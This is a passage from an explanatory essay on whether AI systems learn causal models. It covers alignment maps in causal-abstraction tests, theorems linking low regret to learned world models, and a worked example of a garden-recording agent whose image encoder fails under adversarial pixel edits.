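A high score can also come from how the tester matches internal values to variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between two models under interventions doesn't show where the fine model represents each coarse variable. Testers therefore usually train an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's values so that each variable has its own group of numbers. Training adjusts the map until swapping these groups changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts.

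Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, one can align any algorithm with any network that solves the same task. The theorem also assumes that

- the possible inputs are countable,
- every layer keeps all the information about the input,
- every layer has some setting that produces each possible output, and
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

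Roughly, since no two inputs produce the same internal state, a complicated enough map can treat every state separately, like a lookup table.

In their experiments, the network didn't have to solve the task. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Ann and Ben. The smaller models never learned the task, but with a flexible non-linear map, models of every size scored 100% before training, with random weights.

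The maps worked on new sentences but scored poorly when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. Testing on inputs unlike those used to fit the map therefore exposes some meaningless results. Restricting the map to linear functions also helps. In the largest model, a linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's real ability.

It is unclear how safe the linear restriction is. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although some small recurrent networks use non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the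 task itself.

Even with a well-chosen map, the test covers only the cases in its sample. A network whose features overlap may handle all the usual combinations of features correctly but fail on a rare one that an attacker constructs.

### Inferring a causal model from good decisions

One can also use an agent's decisions to infer what it has learned, without fitting a map to its internal values. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a score. Its regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible one. They prove that an agent with low regret in a large enough range of changed environments must have learned a causal model of its environment.

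The changes, or shifts, are interventions on the environment's variables. Each one alters a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's value, such as fixing it, adding a constant or reversing it. The theorem also covers random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred.

The room with two bulbs and a window shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent scores 1 for correctly guessing whether the room is light. With the first bulb unscrewed, the room is light 75% of the time. Now suppose someone unscrews that bulb with probability q and otherwise makes the room dark. The room is then light with probability 0.75q, so the best guess changes from "dark" to "light" when 0.75q reaches 0.5, at q = 2/3. An observer can raise q until the agent's guess changes, then divide 0.5 by 2/3 to recover the 75%. Switching the bulb on always makes the room light, so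 if someone does that instead of unscrewing it, the guess changes at q = 1/2. The difference between these two values of q shows that the bulb affects whether the room is light.

An observer can reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the score by repeating this for other variables and shifts. The reconstruction is exact if the agent's decisions are optimal, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The theorem holds for almost all tasks in which the decision does not affect the variables that determine the score and no single policy is best in every environment.

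The theorem also assumes that the variables, such as bulbs, windows and rooms, are already defined, and that the shifts are changes to them. It therefore shows that a robust agent must have learned how the given variables affect one another, but it doesn't explain how an agent could discover those variables in raw pixels. Regret is also an expected value, so an agent can fail badly on rare inputs and still have low regret.

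Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the approach to agents whose actions change the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, any of which the agent can reach from any other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent pursues goals that consist of up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then recover each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

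√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for a transition with a probability of 0.5. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound is 0.0067, more than six times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an agent need not have learned about such rare transitions.

Another experiment tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For every goal length, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The recovered transition probabilities were still accurate on average. An agent's model can therefore be accurate on average even if the agent fails completely on some goals.

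Neither theorem covers perception in the ordinary sense. In the 2025 theorem, the agent observes the full state directly and doesn't have to recognise anything. In the 2024 theorem, the agent may observe only some of the variables, but it receives their values directly.

### An agent with a perfect causal model and a fragile encoder

An agent can meet the conditions of the 2024 theorem and still be easy to fool with pixel changes. For example, an agent might control a sound recorder in a garden. Each morning it receives a photograph of the garden and decides whether to record. It scores 1 if it records while birds are singing or leaves the recorder off while they are silent, and 0 otherwise. A cat is in the garden on half of mornings. The birds sing on 10% of mornings with a cat and 90% of mornings without one.

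The given variables are whether there is a cat and whether the birds sing. The agent has an encoder and a planner. The encoder is an ordinary image classifier that reports whether the photograph shows a cat, and it is wrong about 1 in 1,000 ordinary photographs. The planner uses the exact causal model and the current shift to choose the best decision for the reported value.

The theorem requires the agent's observations to be among the given variables, and the pixels are not, so we have to count the photograph and the encoder as part of the agent's policy. This is allowed because the theorem doesn't restrict how an agent produces its decisions. The policy starts from the true value, "cat" or "no cat". The camera turns this value into an ordinary photograph, the encoder processes it, and the planner decides. From outside, the agent appears to observe the cat directly and occasionally act on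 the wrong value.

The other conditions hold too. Recording doesn't affect the birds, and no policy is best in every environment, because the agent should always record if someone makes the birds sing every morning and never record if someone keeps them silent. The planner makes the best use of the encoder's report under any shift. A wrong report lowers the score by at most one point and occurs once in 1,000 mornings, so the regret never exceeds 0.001. Without a shift, the agent's average score is 0.8992, and the best possible is 0.9. An observer could therefore reconstruct a nearly exact causal model from the agent's decisions, including the fact that cats silence birds.

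Now an attacker perturbs every photograph so that the encoder gives the wrong report. The agent is then right on 10% of mornings instead of 90%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the attack changes neither the cats nor the birds and so isn't one of the shifts the theorem covers. An encoder that never erred on ordinary photographs would bring the regret down to zero and make the reconstructed model exact, but it could still fail on photographs that only an attacker would produce.

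### What it costs to count pixel edits as shifts

One could reply that the variables should have included the pixels. Richens and Everitt list noisy inputs and adversarial robustness among the changes that can be represented as interventions. Suppose we add the pixels and require low regret under every small edit that leaves the cat visible. We must also hide the edits from the agent, since it could subtract any edit it knew exactly. The agent must then make nearly the same decision for every version of a photograph that these edits can produce. The agent with the fragile encoder fails this test, so the theorem no longer implies that it has a causal model.

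To apply this stronger requirement, someone has to specify which edits count. The theorem's own class of interventions is far too broad, because it includes painting every pixel grey or replacing the cat with lawn. An agent that made the same decision under all such edits would have to ignore the photograph, and its average score in the garden would fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

We must therefore allow only edits that keep the human label, which means supplying the human cells ourselves. The theorem would then show that an agent that respects those cells has learned how the human variables affect one another. It could not show that robust agents discover those variables, because we put them into the requirement. Using a norm ball avoids asking people about every edit, but the ball only approximates a human cell.

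Another drawback of the requirement is that hardly any existing image model would meet it. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 network gets more than a fifth of images wrong under attack. If each correct answer scores 1, its regret would be far above 0.001, so we can conclude little about it from a theorem about agents with low regret.

We could instead keep the theorem's original form, in which the agent knows about every shift. If the pixels were among the variables, low regret would then imply that the agent had learned how each pixel value depends on the presence of a cat, which people do not need to know to recognise one.

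### Poor eyesight or the wrong variable?

On one view, the garden agent has the right causal model but misreads photographs. If a person looked at the photographs and typed in "cat" or "no cat", the planner would make the right decision under every shift, even with attacked photographs. Richens and Everitt use the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment, but must also know how it affects disease to assess the patients. If that doctor misread a smudged chart, we would not conclude that the doctor didn't understand the disease. On this view, the agent's only fault is similarly in how it reads its input, and a better encoder would fix it.

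On the opposing view, the agent never represented the human variable. Its planner uses the encoder's output, and the encoder groups pictures differently from the way people do, and may even classify some noise as a cat. The planner's model is then about a property that happens to coincide with the presence of a cat in ordinary photographs.

Whether a mistaken report shows that a system has the wrong variable depends on what the variable is supposed to be. The cat is in the garden whether or not anyone photographs it. A person looking at the photograph has to infer that the cat is there, and can get this wrong while still having the right variable. The garden agent's mistake is therefore more naturally explained as poor perception. For an image classifier whose whole task is to name the object shown, the variable is a way of grouping pictures. A network that groups them differently has a different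 variable, and it has no separate knowledge of cats that could be correct.

Even for the garden agent, the diagnosis of poor eyesight needs support. The planner should treat the encoder's report as evidence about the cat, which other evidence can outweigh. One could test this by letting the agent hear the birds after each decision. If the photographs seem to show an empty garden but the birds are silent for ten mornings in a row, the agent should start to doubt the photographs, since without a cat such a silence would happen only once in ten billion times. If it still accepted every report, we would have little reason to say that its variable represents the cat rather than the encoder's output.

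Many real systems also lack a clear separation between an encoder and a planner. In the language model that Qu and Gomes studied, for example, an irrelevant clause seemed to corrupt the plan of operations rather than the reading of the text. Better perception would not prevent such an error, so poor perception is a less plausible explanation for language models' errors than for the garden agent's.
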